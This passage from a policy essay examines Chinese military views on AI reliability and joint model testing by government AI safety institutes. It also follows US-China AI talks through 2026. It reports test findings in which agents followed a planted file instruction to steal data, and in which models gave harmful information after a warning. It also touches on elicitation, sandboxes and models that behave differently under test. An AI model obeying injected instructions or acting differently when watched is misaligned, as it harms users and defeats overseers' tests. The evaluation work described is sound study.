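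The authors also thought China lacked some of the means to fix these faults. It has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are milder than real fighting. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Others said that China lacked agreed standards for testing AI weapons, and that no army could test an autonomous weapon in every situation the weapon might face.

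Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence policy. Many of them could not have known about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the boldest criticism. But they were writing for specialists at home, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for the RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese military researchers still complained of scarce data, but they now also wrote about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Some warned that AI makes errors so unlike human ones that its users may overlook them. Others feared hidden backdoors in the software.

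Wang and colleagues at RAND found little in these publications about AI escalating a war or humans losing control of it, whereas Bresnick found a good deal about both. This is probably partly because they searched differently. Bresnick looked for articles that paired AI with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", while Wang's team read mostly engineering journals. Wang and colleagues add that the PLA may discuss such matters in secret or leave them to civilians. The army's engineers mostly write about reliability as something they need to fight well, so an American safety researcher and a Chinese military engineer could want the same method for different reasons.

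The PLA's official newspaper insists that commanders must keep the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles making this point in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Since nothing appears in the newspaper without permission, the counts reflect the view the PLA wants to be seen to hold. The newspaper's writers also warn that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets.

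Lim points to a problem that no foreign safety method would fix. Xi Jinping has removed most of his top commanders, which gives the remaining officers a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. Planning software that learns from their reports will learn the exaggerations. Systems that rely on radar or cameras would be much less affected.

Distrust of officers might also lead leaders to put an AI system into service before their engineers trust it. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, Bresnick and two CSET colleagues found that China's leaders doubt their own chain of command and hope AI will make up for the army's lack of combat experience.

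### What the Pentagon wants

The United States has the same needs. The Defense Department's 2019 AI strategy called for systems that were "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure", and the principles it adopted in 2020 also included reliability. Its research agency, DARPA, has funded work on both complaints that Bresnick found in China. The agency's Explainable AI programme studied how to make a model's decisions understandable to its users, and its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme worked on inputs designed to fool a model.

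An army may still field a system before it is reliable. In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre judge that militaries arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind, partly because accidents are routine in military life. This pressure is strongest just before and during a war. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

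### Civilian models in military use

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. In a Reuters investigation, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) report that the team started with Llama 2 13B, a language model that the American company Meta had released for public download. The researchers fine-tuned it, training it further on their own examples, to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders.

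Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company can do little to enforce them once a model is public. ChatBIT may have been of little use. Its makers used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean". They did not say whether anyone had put it into service. In a separate paper, two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 in training for electronic warfare.

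By 2025 Chinese military buyers were asking for DeepSeek's models by name. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on them, and reports that private rather than state-owned firms won most of the contracts. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025).

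The reports from 2026 show wider use. In November, two US House committees reported that the PLA was using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training and had sought servers able to run them for a command system. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises their findings. The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, so they have a motive to stress the threat, but they cite the PLA's own procurement records.

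American companies supply their own country's forces more openly. In November 2024, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and contractors use Llama. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An army may want a reliable model that does not refuse requests, and CSET notes a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over safeguards and battlefield use on classified systems.

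These cases are good evidence that general-purpose knowledge gets used in military work. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) explains that this happens easily because developers can fine-tune one base model to summarise intelligence, label satellite images or help choose targets. The company that trained the model has already paid for most of the work.

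These examples are much weaker evidence about safety research. ChatBIT's makers took a whole model, whose knowledge came mainly from the text Meta had trained it on, and a joint safety project need not share a model at all. The closest case to a leak of safety work may be one from July 2026, in which Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, as Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*. A model that learns from another model's answers can pick up some of its habits, including those that came from human feedback. If that happened here, the researchers gained some of the results of safety training without learning the method, and without any scientific exchange. A clear case of harm from shared research would be an army adopting a safety method and then trusting a weapon that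 it had previously held back. None of the Chinese or American examples shows this.

### The dilemma over testing

Horowitz and Scharre discuss how governments could publish their procedures for testing military AI or agree on common testing standards. Either step should ease the pressure to cut testing short. But if it worked, a rival would also learn to test well, which would make its weapons more effective. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a government could share the outline of its procedures and withhold the technical methods. They leave open whether a rival's unsafe AI or its improved AI is the greater danger.

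This worry is more than theoretical, because the Chinese articles describe test standards as one of the things the PLA lacks. Bresnick still recommends that the two countries discuss test standards. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, Imbrie and Kania describe the same trade-off for safety cooperation in general and point out that it could help rivals field better military AI, and field it sooner. They leave the question of how much different countries care about reliability when they put a weapon into service to further study.

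### A worked example

Suppose a rival's navy has a drone that misidentifies a ship on 2 per cent of its missions. Because the navy does not trust the drone, it flies only 100 missions a year and can expect two misidentifications. Shared research then halves the error rate to 1 per cent. The navy now trusts the drone and flies 300 missions a year, so the expected number of misidentifications rises to three.

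Dividing the old failure rate by the new one gives the break-even increase in missions. Here 2 divided by 1 is 2, so accidents fall only if the navy flies less than twice as many missions, which means fewer than 200. If the research had cut the failure rate to a tenth, the navy could have flown almost ten times as often and still had fewer accidents. American officials worried about risk compensation with nuclear locks because of the same arithmetic.

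The example so far includes only accidents, but the drone also harms the neighbour when it works. Suppose each failure does the neighbour 100 points of harm, because it might start an unwanted fight, and each successful mission does 1 point, because it makes the rival a little stronger.

| Situation | Missions | Failures | Cost of failures | Cost of successful missions | Total cost to the neighbour |
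|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 2 | 200 | 98 | 298 |
| Sharing, same use | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| Sharing, use rises by half | 150 | 1.5 | 150 | 148.5 | 298.5 |
| Sharing, use triples | 300 | 3 | 300 | 297 | 597 |
| No sharing, but use triples anyway | 300 | 6 | 600 | 294 | 894 |

After sharing, the neighbour loses an average of 1.99 points per mission, from a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 points and a 99 per cent chance of losing 1. Dividing the original loss of 298 points by 1.99 gives a break-even point of about 150 missions, compared with 200 if the rival's added strength is ignored. If a successful mission hurt the neighbour as much as a failure, any increase in the number of missions would leave the neighbour worse off.

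The answer changes in the last row of the table, where the rival would have flown 300 missions even with the unreliable drone. In that case, sharing cuts the neighbour's losses from 894 to 597. The decision therefore depends more on whether the rival was waiting for a better drone than on how much the research improves it. The Chinese journal articles suggest that distrust holds the PLA back, while the procurement records show it experimenting widely with AI. Both can be true, since an army may try out a lot of AI and still rely on very little of it.

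The example also leaves out the drone's operators. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that better systems can make users overconfident and stop them looking for errors. If operators caught half of the drone's mistakes when it failed on 2 per cent of missions, but none when it failed on 1 per cent, one mistake per 100 missions would get through in both cases. The research would not have improved safety, although the navy would believe that it had.

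### Whether a safer rival is a safer neighbour

The best argument for helping a rival make its AI more reliable is that an accident with an autonomous weapon is hard to tell from a deliberate attack. If a drone fires on a foreign ship, the crew cannot tell whether an admiral ordered it or the software failed. A drone that has lost contact with its base may also not receive an order to stop. Many of the writers Bresnick read also fear that untrustworthy AI could start or widen a war.

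The argument is strongest for systems that warn of a nuclear attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged it a false alarm. That system did not use machine learning. Horowitz points out that a machine-learning version would have to train on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones, and that officers might trust it too much to do what Petrov did. If Russia or China adopted such a system, Americans would be safer if it worked well. A failure would do great harm, while a reliable system would barely disadvantage the United States unless it planned an attack.

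Opponents of sharing can reply that most military AI is unlike a warning system. In a war, the neighbour in the example would face 297 successful drone missions instead of 98, so the more reliable drones would put its sailors in greater danger. Reliability also doesn't prevent every accident. Horowitz and Scharre warn that AI that works as designed could speed up combat until people can no longer control it, because each side would have to hand decisions to machines to keep pace. Leaders who trust their weapons may also be more willing to use them.

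Chinese military scholars make this last argument about the United States. Wang and colleagues quote Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology and two co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. From Beijing's perspective, then, the United States is the adversary whose reliable weapons are a concern. The Chinese authors in Bresnick's study who thought the United States was ahead would have reason to expect American forces could use a shared discovery sooner than their own.

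The danger of helping a rival also depends on how secure it feels. Horowitz argues that a nuclear state confident that its weapons would survive a first strike has less reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Both better AI and bad AI are more worrying in the hands of a frightened government.

A government that shares general-purpose reliability research with a rival often cannot control how the rival applies it. It would probably prefer to improve the rival's warning systems without improving its drones, but a method that prevents false alarms about missiles could also give a commander the confidence to deploy drones.

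## Joint testing by government AI safety institutes

The AI safety research that governments have shared most is evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. Several countries now have an AI safety institute, a government body that runs such tests, and the ten members of an international network have compared their methods since November 2024. The network is the closest working example of the research Horowitz and Scharre had in mind, but its members are allies and friendly states, and China does not belong to it.

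### The network's members and its new name

Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. The following May, at another summit, in Seoul, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network to link them, according to TIME. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. The network's aims are safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and wider sharing of information, according to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the standards agency that houses the American institute.

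The word "safety" has since largely disappeared from these bodies' names. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of a wider shift in approach. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator. Two months later NIST (2026) promised that the American center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

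The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it had by then finished its first guide to best practice and planned to work next on testing AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks.

China's absence from the network probably had more to do with politics than with its lack of an official institute. In January 2025 RAND noted that China had no official national body of this kind, although several Chinese institutions did similar work. That can't be the whole reason, because some members take part through other government offices. The fact sheet on the network's launch also announced an American taskforce, with members from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, to test AI models for national security, partly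 to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The United States saw testing partly as protection against China, so it had little reason to invite China to join.

China gained a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association represents China in discussions abroad, while its members do the research and testing. American officials seeking a partner would therefore deal with a coalition rather than a single government laboratory like Britain's.

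### Three joint exercises

The network has run three joint tests, each more ambitious than the last.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, in the knowledge test | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual test, presented February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responding safely to harmful requests | 10 | Every member except the US |
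| Agent test, published July 2025 | Two models for fraud and data leaks; two others for hacking | Acting safely with software tools; solving hacking puzzles | 9, in the fraud and leak tests | Every member except the US |

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose a model that anyone could download and three public tests, two of which they knew were probably too easy. They wanted to see whether three governments could get the same result from the same test. At first, Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9 per cent on the mathematics test, while the Americans scored it at 96.4. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams compared code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how each team's software extracted the final answer from the text, and to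 limits on how long the model could reason. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

The scores on the reading test differed because the institutes chose to prompt the model differently, not because of a mistake. The model had to answer questions about a passage, including some that the passage did not answer. The US institute told it to reason step by step and spent time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 73.3 with the UK institute's basic instructions and no examples, and 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples.

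*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the multilingual exercise, which tested whether safeguards built mainly in English hold up in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Native speakers and another AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable. On average, the native speakers accepted 85.1 per cent of one tested model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English.

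The AI judge was less reliable than the human judges. It disagreed with them on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. Most often, the model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the warning.

The testers also found that whether a response is harmful depends on where the user lives. Canada's institute tested Cantonese, using Hong Kong's dialect but judging the responses by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about breaking copyright did not make sense in that setting. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so there would be nothing wrong with a model helping someone copy it there.

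For the agent exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave models simulated tools for tasks such as sending messages or moving money. Some requests were plainly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to steal data. The stronger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the weaker one in about 23 per cent. The AI judges again often disagreed with people, in 15 to 41 per cent of cases depending on the judge and the language.

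Canada's testers noticed that a model can look safe because it is incompetent. In Farsi, agents often tried to carry out a criminal request but failed because they could not use the translated tools. The testers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. The concern here is that added capability makes models less safe, whereas the usual worry is that safety work adds capability. A government comparing two countries' models on safety would therefore also have to compare their capabilities.

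Britain led a separate group of tests on hacking, which Australia and the European Union also ran. Two models attempted each puzzle in two public sets, one of 40 hard puzzles and one of 79 easier ones, ten times. The testers learned mostly about their own testing methods. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Thirteen per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's showed signs of faults in the test environment. One puzzle gave the model the wrong name for a file it had to open, which alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

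The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the testers used American software to run the harder hacking puzzles. Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed the agent exercise with a joint test of how agents expose sensitive data during ordinary work, without being attacked.

### The British and American tests of unreleased models

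Britain and the United States did more extensive joint testing with each other than with the rest of the network. They tested unreleased models from leading American companies, including for dangerous abilities, whereas the network's pilot used a model that was already public.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes first shared results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software, along with its safeguards, but ran what they called "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). This was closer to coordination than collaboration, but Bucknall and colleagues use testing by the two institutes as their example of collaboration because both worked towards one shared goal.

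The next model was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI gave both institutes access before releasing the full version, and in December 2024 the institutes published a joint report on its skills in hacking, biology and software development. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the others could. The institutes cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

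Joint testing requires trust between governments and from the company whose model is tested. OpenAI had to let officials of two countries examine a product its competitors had not seen. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may stop sharing information if an institute passes it on too widely. She thinks Britain and America should withhold test results on unreleased models from the wider network, though they might share them with certain trusted allies.

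### How a test can help a developer

A good evaluation of dangerous abilities requires skills, questions and answers that are also useful to someone trying to build those abilities. Sharing tests can therefore be risky, even though they seem safer to share than training methods because they only measure a model.

The skills are those of elicitation, the techniques for drawing the best possible performance out of a model. Testers need them because a model that fails a hacking test after one clumsy prompt might pass after a better one, and a criminal would keep trying. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" the abilities of a model that has finished training. The guide recommends three steps:

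1. The tester tries out ideas by hand on a few questions, perhaps two to five.
2. The tester then adjusts the prompts and settings, such as how long the model reasons, on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions.
3. The tester runs the final version once on the remaining questions and reports only that score, so that it doesn't reflect tuning to those particular questions.

In the pilot's reading test, the American team used reasoning prompts and detailed instructions to score more than nine points above the British team with an identical model. A company improving its product would use much the same methods. A rival that learned good elicitation for hacking could get more out of the models it already had, without training new ones.

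However, elicitation does not always help. In the agent exercise, extra reasoning instructions made no significant difference to hacking scores, and the plain prompts scored highest. The network has also published its general approach, where Chinese developers can read it. The sensitive information is what works on a particular dangerous task, such as the prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

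The questions can also help a developer train a model. RAND's warning that a hacking test could train a model to hack applies to any good set of questions and answers. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry and science department (ISED), developers can also use a published set to generate thousands of similar examples. Training on these examples makes the test useless for measuring the model. Thurnherr points out that leaked results could also direct a competitor towards research it had not thought promising.

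Joint tests of weapons knowledge can also expose sensitive information, because whoever marks the answers must know the right ones. A set of questions on making a nerve agent is partly a set of instructions. It also shows which steps a government considers difficult and how much its own experts know. Bucknall and colleagues list this exposure of national security information as a risk of cooperating on such tests. The United States gave this testing to its national taskforce, which covers nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional military questions, and kept it separate from the network's exercises.

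### Protecting the questions and the model

The network protected sensitive information mainly by choosing test subjects that revealed little. The pilot used public tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, and the hacking puzzles were also public. The fraud and data-leak tests used simulated tools, so the agents could not cause real harm. For most of the work, using open models also meant that no company had to reveal anything new.

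Members also share testing software without sharing the sensitive content they might run on it, so the software is a narrow interface, like the docking ring of Apollo–Soyuz. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot send questions to a model, record its answers and calculate the scores. Thurnherr proposes sharing such tools with the whole network by default, along with testing standards and definitions of AI incidents, and deciding case by case whether to share detailed methods, including how to elicit dangerous abilities.

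For sensitive content, ISED proposes giving different audiences different levels of detail. The public would learn how testers built and checked a set of dangerous questions, perhaps with a few invented examples. Trusted governments could see more under controls, and the model's developer would get details of the weaknesses testers found. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests similar levels for biology, drawing on discussions among AI companies. Testers can also keep some questions secret permanently. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the secret ones, it has probably seen the published ones in training.

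The institutes could also use a private test environment, which keeps the developer's model secret from the examiner and the examiner's questions secret from the developer. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025) argues that current methods do not adequately protect both parties and are particularly weak at protecting the examiner.

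Secrecy also makes results harder to trust. The pilot teams had to share their code and logs to find out why their mathematics scores differed. If China and the United States each tested their own models in private and exchanged only scores, neither government could tell whether a six-point difference came from the models or from a fault in one side's software.

A government could also make its model look safer by testing it with only basic prompts. On a test of hacking ability, for example, the model would probably score lower, and nobody would have to lie about the result. The partner would need to see the prompts and logs to detect this, but those records reveal elicitation methods.

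### Allies as evidence about rivals

The network is good evidence that governments can test AI together at little risk if they choose harmless subjects. Its members have also learned useful lessons about translation, faulty test environments and AI judges. But its first guide to best practice covers only automated tests of language models. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards and whether a model would help someone do harm, and these subjects are closer to what governments fear.

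The exercises have had no known leaks, but they involved almost no sensitive information, so this is weak evidence that cooperation with a rival would be secure. The more sensitive testing stayed inside one government or between two that already exchanged secret intelligence. Any reasons Britain and the United States have to withhold some results from France or Japan apply more strongly to China.

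The exercises also cannot show whether joint testing creates trust, because the members already trusted one another. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, and most of the other members have military ties with the United States. Ding's account of nuclear locks implies that such countries could share complicated technical work. A better test would be whether officials who began as strangers or opponents became willing to share their logs, but the network has never faced that situation. Its name changes and the American absence from two exercises suggest that a new government can weaken cooperation even among friendly countries.

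China could join an exercise like the network's without seeing anyone's secrets. The network has already tested models in Mandarin, with Australia's institute contributing, and native speakers from China could have helped. Tests for fraud and leaks of personal data might suit both governments, since each has reason to prevent these harms. Testing refusals would be more difficult, as Canada's institute ran into trouble over the copyright of a single poem. Chinese and American testers would have to decide whether a model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen protests has passed or failed.

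## American and Chinese AI safety scientists and their governments' talks

China stayed outside the testing network, but Chinese and American scientists have worked together on AI safety for years without their governments arranging it. They co-write papers, and some of the best-known researchers in both countries have signed joint statements. The two governments opened official talks on AI in May 2024. By late November 2026 they had agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but their published outcomes included no joint research.

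### Papers with authors in both countries

Co-authorship is the best evidence of joint research, because co-authors have usually worked on the same problem, often with the same data. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and AI safety follows the same pattern. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it stayed ahead in every later year they counted. Still, a large majority of American work on AI safety had no foreign co-author.

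The count stops at 2022 because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. It misses almost everything since ChatGPT appeared and the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. It classifies authors by the country of their institution, so a Chinese doctoral student at an American university counts as American. A paper with authors in several foreign countries counts once for each of those countries.

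This cooperation grew without either government planning it, as academics looked for colleagues who knew something they needed and companies looked for talent. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and greatly advanced the field. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company. Both countries benefited from the discovery, and China also gained experienced people.

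Co-authored papers come closer to what Horowitz and Scharre proposed than anything the governments have done, because the work is civilian, joint and about AI safety. If such research readily built trust between states, some sign might have appeared, but relations between Washington and Beijing worsened in the same years that China became the Americans' main partner. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because trade and Taiwan affect those relations far more than a few hundred scientists do, and nobody presented the papers to either government as a diplomatic gesture.

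### Statements and shared reviews

The best-known meetings between Chinese and Western scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Senior computer scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, meet for a few days and sign a joint statement, but do their research at home. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, so they have a stake in such contacts.

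The Singapore Consensus of 2025 came from a meeting of more than 100 researchers, including Americans and Chinese. It lists research that its signatories think the field should do on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use. It argues that rival companies and countries have reason to share some of this work because they would all suffer from an accident. Each signatory can follow the list without contacting the others.

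The International AI Safety Report is a little closer to joint work than a signed page of principles, because agreeing on what the evidence shows takes more argument. Bengio chaired about 100 experts who reviewed the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm, and published the first full edition in January 2025. China and the United States were among the thirty countries that nominated advisers. But the experts summarised published studies and ran no experiments together.

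Most of the remaining contact consists of talks. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, some of which include people from countries other than China and the United States, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI policy at the research institute GovAI.

Only the papers are joint research in the strict sense, and they are also the most likely way for know-how to pass between the two sides. A statement of red lines reveals almost no know-how, since it is written to be published. Drafting one may still bring together people who would otherwise never meet, and agreeing on the wording gives them practice with each other's terms.

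### The official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

In 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping became the first American and Chinese presidents to discuss AI with each other. On 14 May 2024, officials from both countries met in Geneva to compare views on its risks. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans reported raising China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese reported protesting against American restrictions on their industry. The governments had planned further rounds, but none took place for two years.

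In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the two also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the announced wording doesn't go that far. Under that wording, either country could use AI to warn an officer of incoming missiles, as long as a person decided whether to fire back.

The two governments returned to the subject during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A month earlier, the American company Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting such models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Beijing wanted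 to discuss guardrails because America led in AI. The delegations did not formalise the dialogue in May, and by July the governments had announced few details.

The talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles economic policy, in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion in that round the first held under US-China trade consultations. Bessent also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

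Five days later Xi ended a state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists as its seventh item an agreement to establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version used much the same words but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that name, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese list still used "AI". The difference reflects Trump's taste more than diplomacy, but it is a small obstacle to the shared vocabulary that joint work needs.

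On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest anyone in either government came to describing technical cooperation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI should never take major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the meeting included this agreement. Three days before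 the meeting, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of AI talks would take place on 27 November and that preparations would again go through the trade consultations.

None of these outcomes includes joint research. Exchanging best practices for testing would be coordination, since each country would still test its own models and describe how it did so. That could still matter a good deal, because a full account of good testing includes elicitation. American policy leaves little room for more. The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead. China has asked for more, though only in general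 terms. On 13 November the foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged visiting American politicians and business people to support more dialogue and cooperation on science, technology and AI. He also objected to treating such subjects too readily as matters of security, as VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports.

### What former American negotiators expect

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled two groups of experts on what an official dialogue might achieve. One group had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was taking part in current Track II talks on AI safety. They gave each of twelve possible topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress and one for the topic's importance to reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

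Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress. These were nuclear risk, where the 2024 statement already existed, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet depends on. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. This difference doesn't show which group is right, because people who give their time to unofficial talks presumably believe in them, while former officials remember talks that failed.

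Of the two topics, only the software one would need technical people from both countries to work closely together. Kimmel notes that a statement of principles might help, but that the work itself would require this close cooperation. The work is also clearly dual-use, because when a model finds a security hole for someone to repair, an attacker could use the same finding to break in.

When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were limits on the help AI gives to people seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; controls on models with dangerous biological knowledge; risks from non-state groups; and renewed discussion of nuclear risk. Kimmel argues that the governments' interests generally align on the first three and that experts can discuss those threats in technical terms. But even the allied institutes left weapons knowledge out of the network's joint tests, and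 a shared interest in the subject does not make it safer for rivals to study it together.

Kimmel proposes starting with easy exchanges of information in a working group and building up to technical cooperation. Siegfried Hecker wanted the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s to begin with scientific research instead, because it built trust fastest.

Other Americans who support dialogue also expect modest results. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He wants specialists to compare methods for judging whether people could lose control of a model and for testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test. He also wants them to discuss sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to keep a model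 from reaching the outside world during tests. These are active research questions, so the exchanges he proposes would bring officials closer to joint safety research than anything in the September agreement. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not the right model because the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for it.

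Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing, supports dialogue as "self-preservation", because talking shows Americans where China is going with AI and where it fails (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a sensible argument for an American audience sceptical of the talks, but it would also confirm the suspicions of any Chinese official who thinks the Americans come to collect intelligence.

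### The copying accusations

Many American critics think the talks mainly benefit Beijing. Kimmel writes that for some policymakers, "the top AI safety risk is China itself". Bessent, the head of the American delegation, partly shares that view. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

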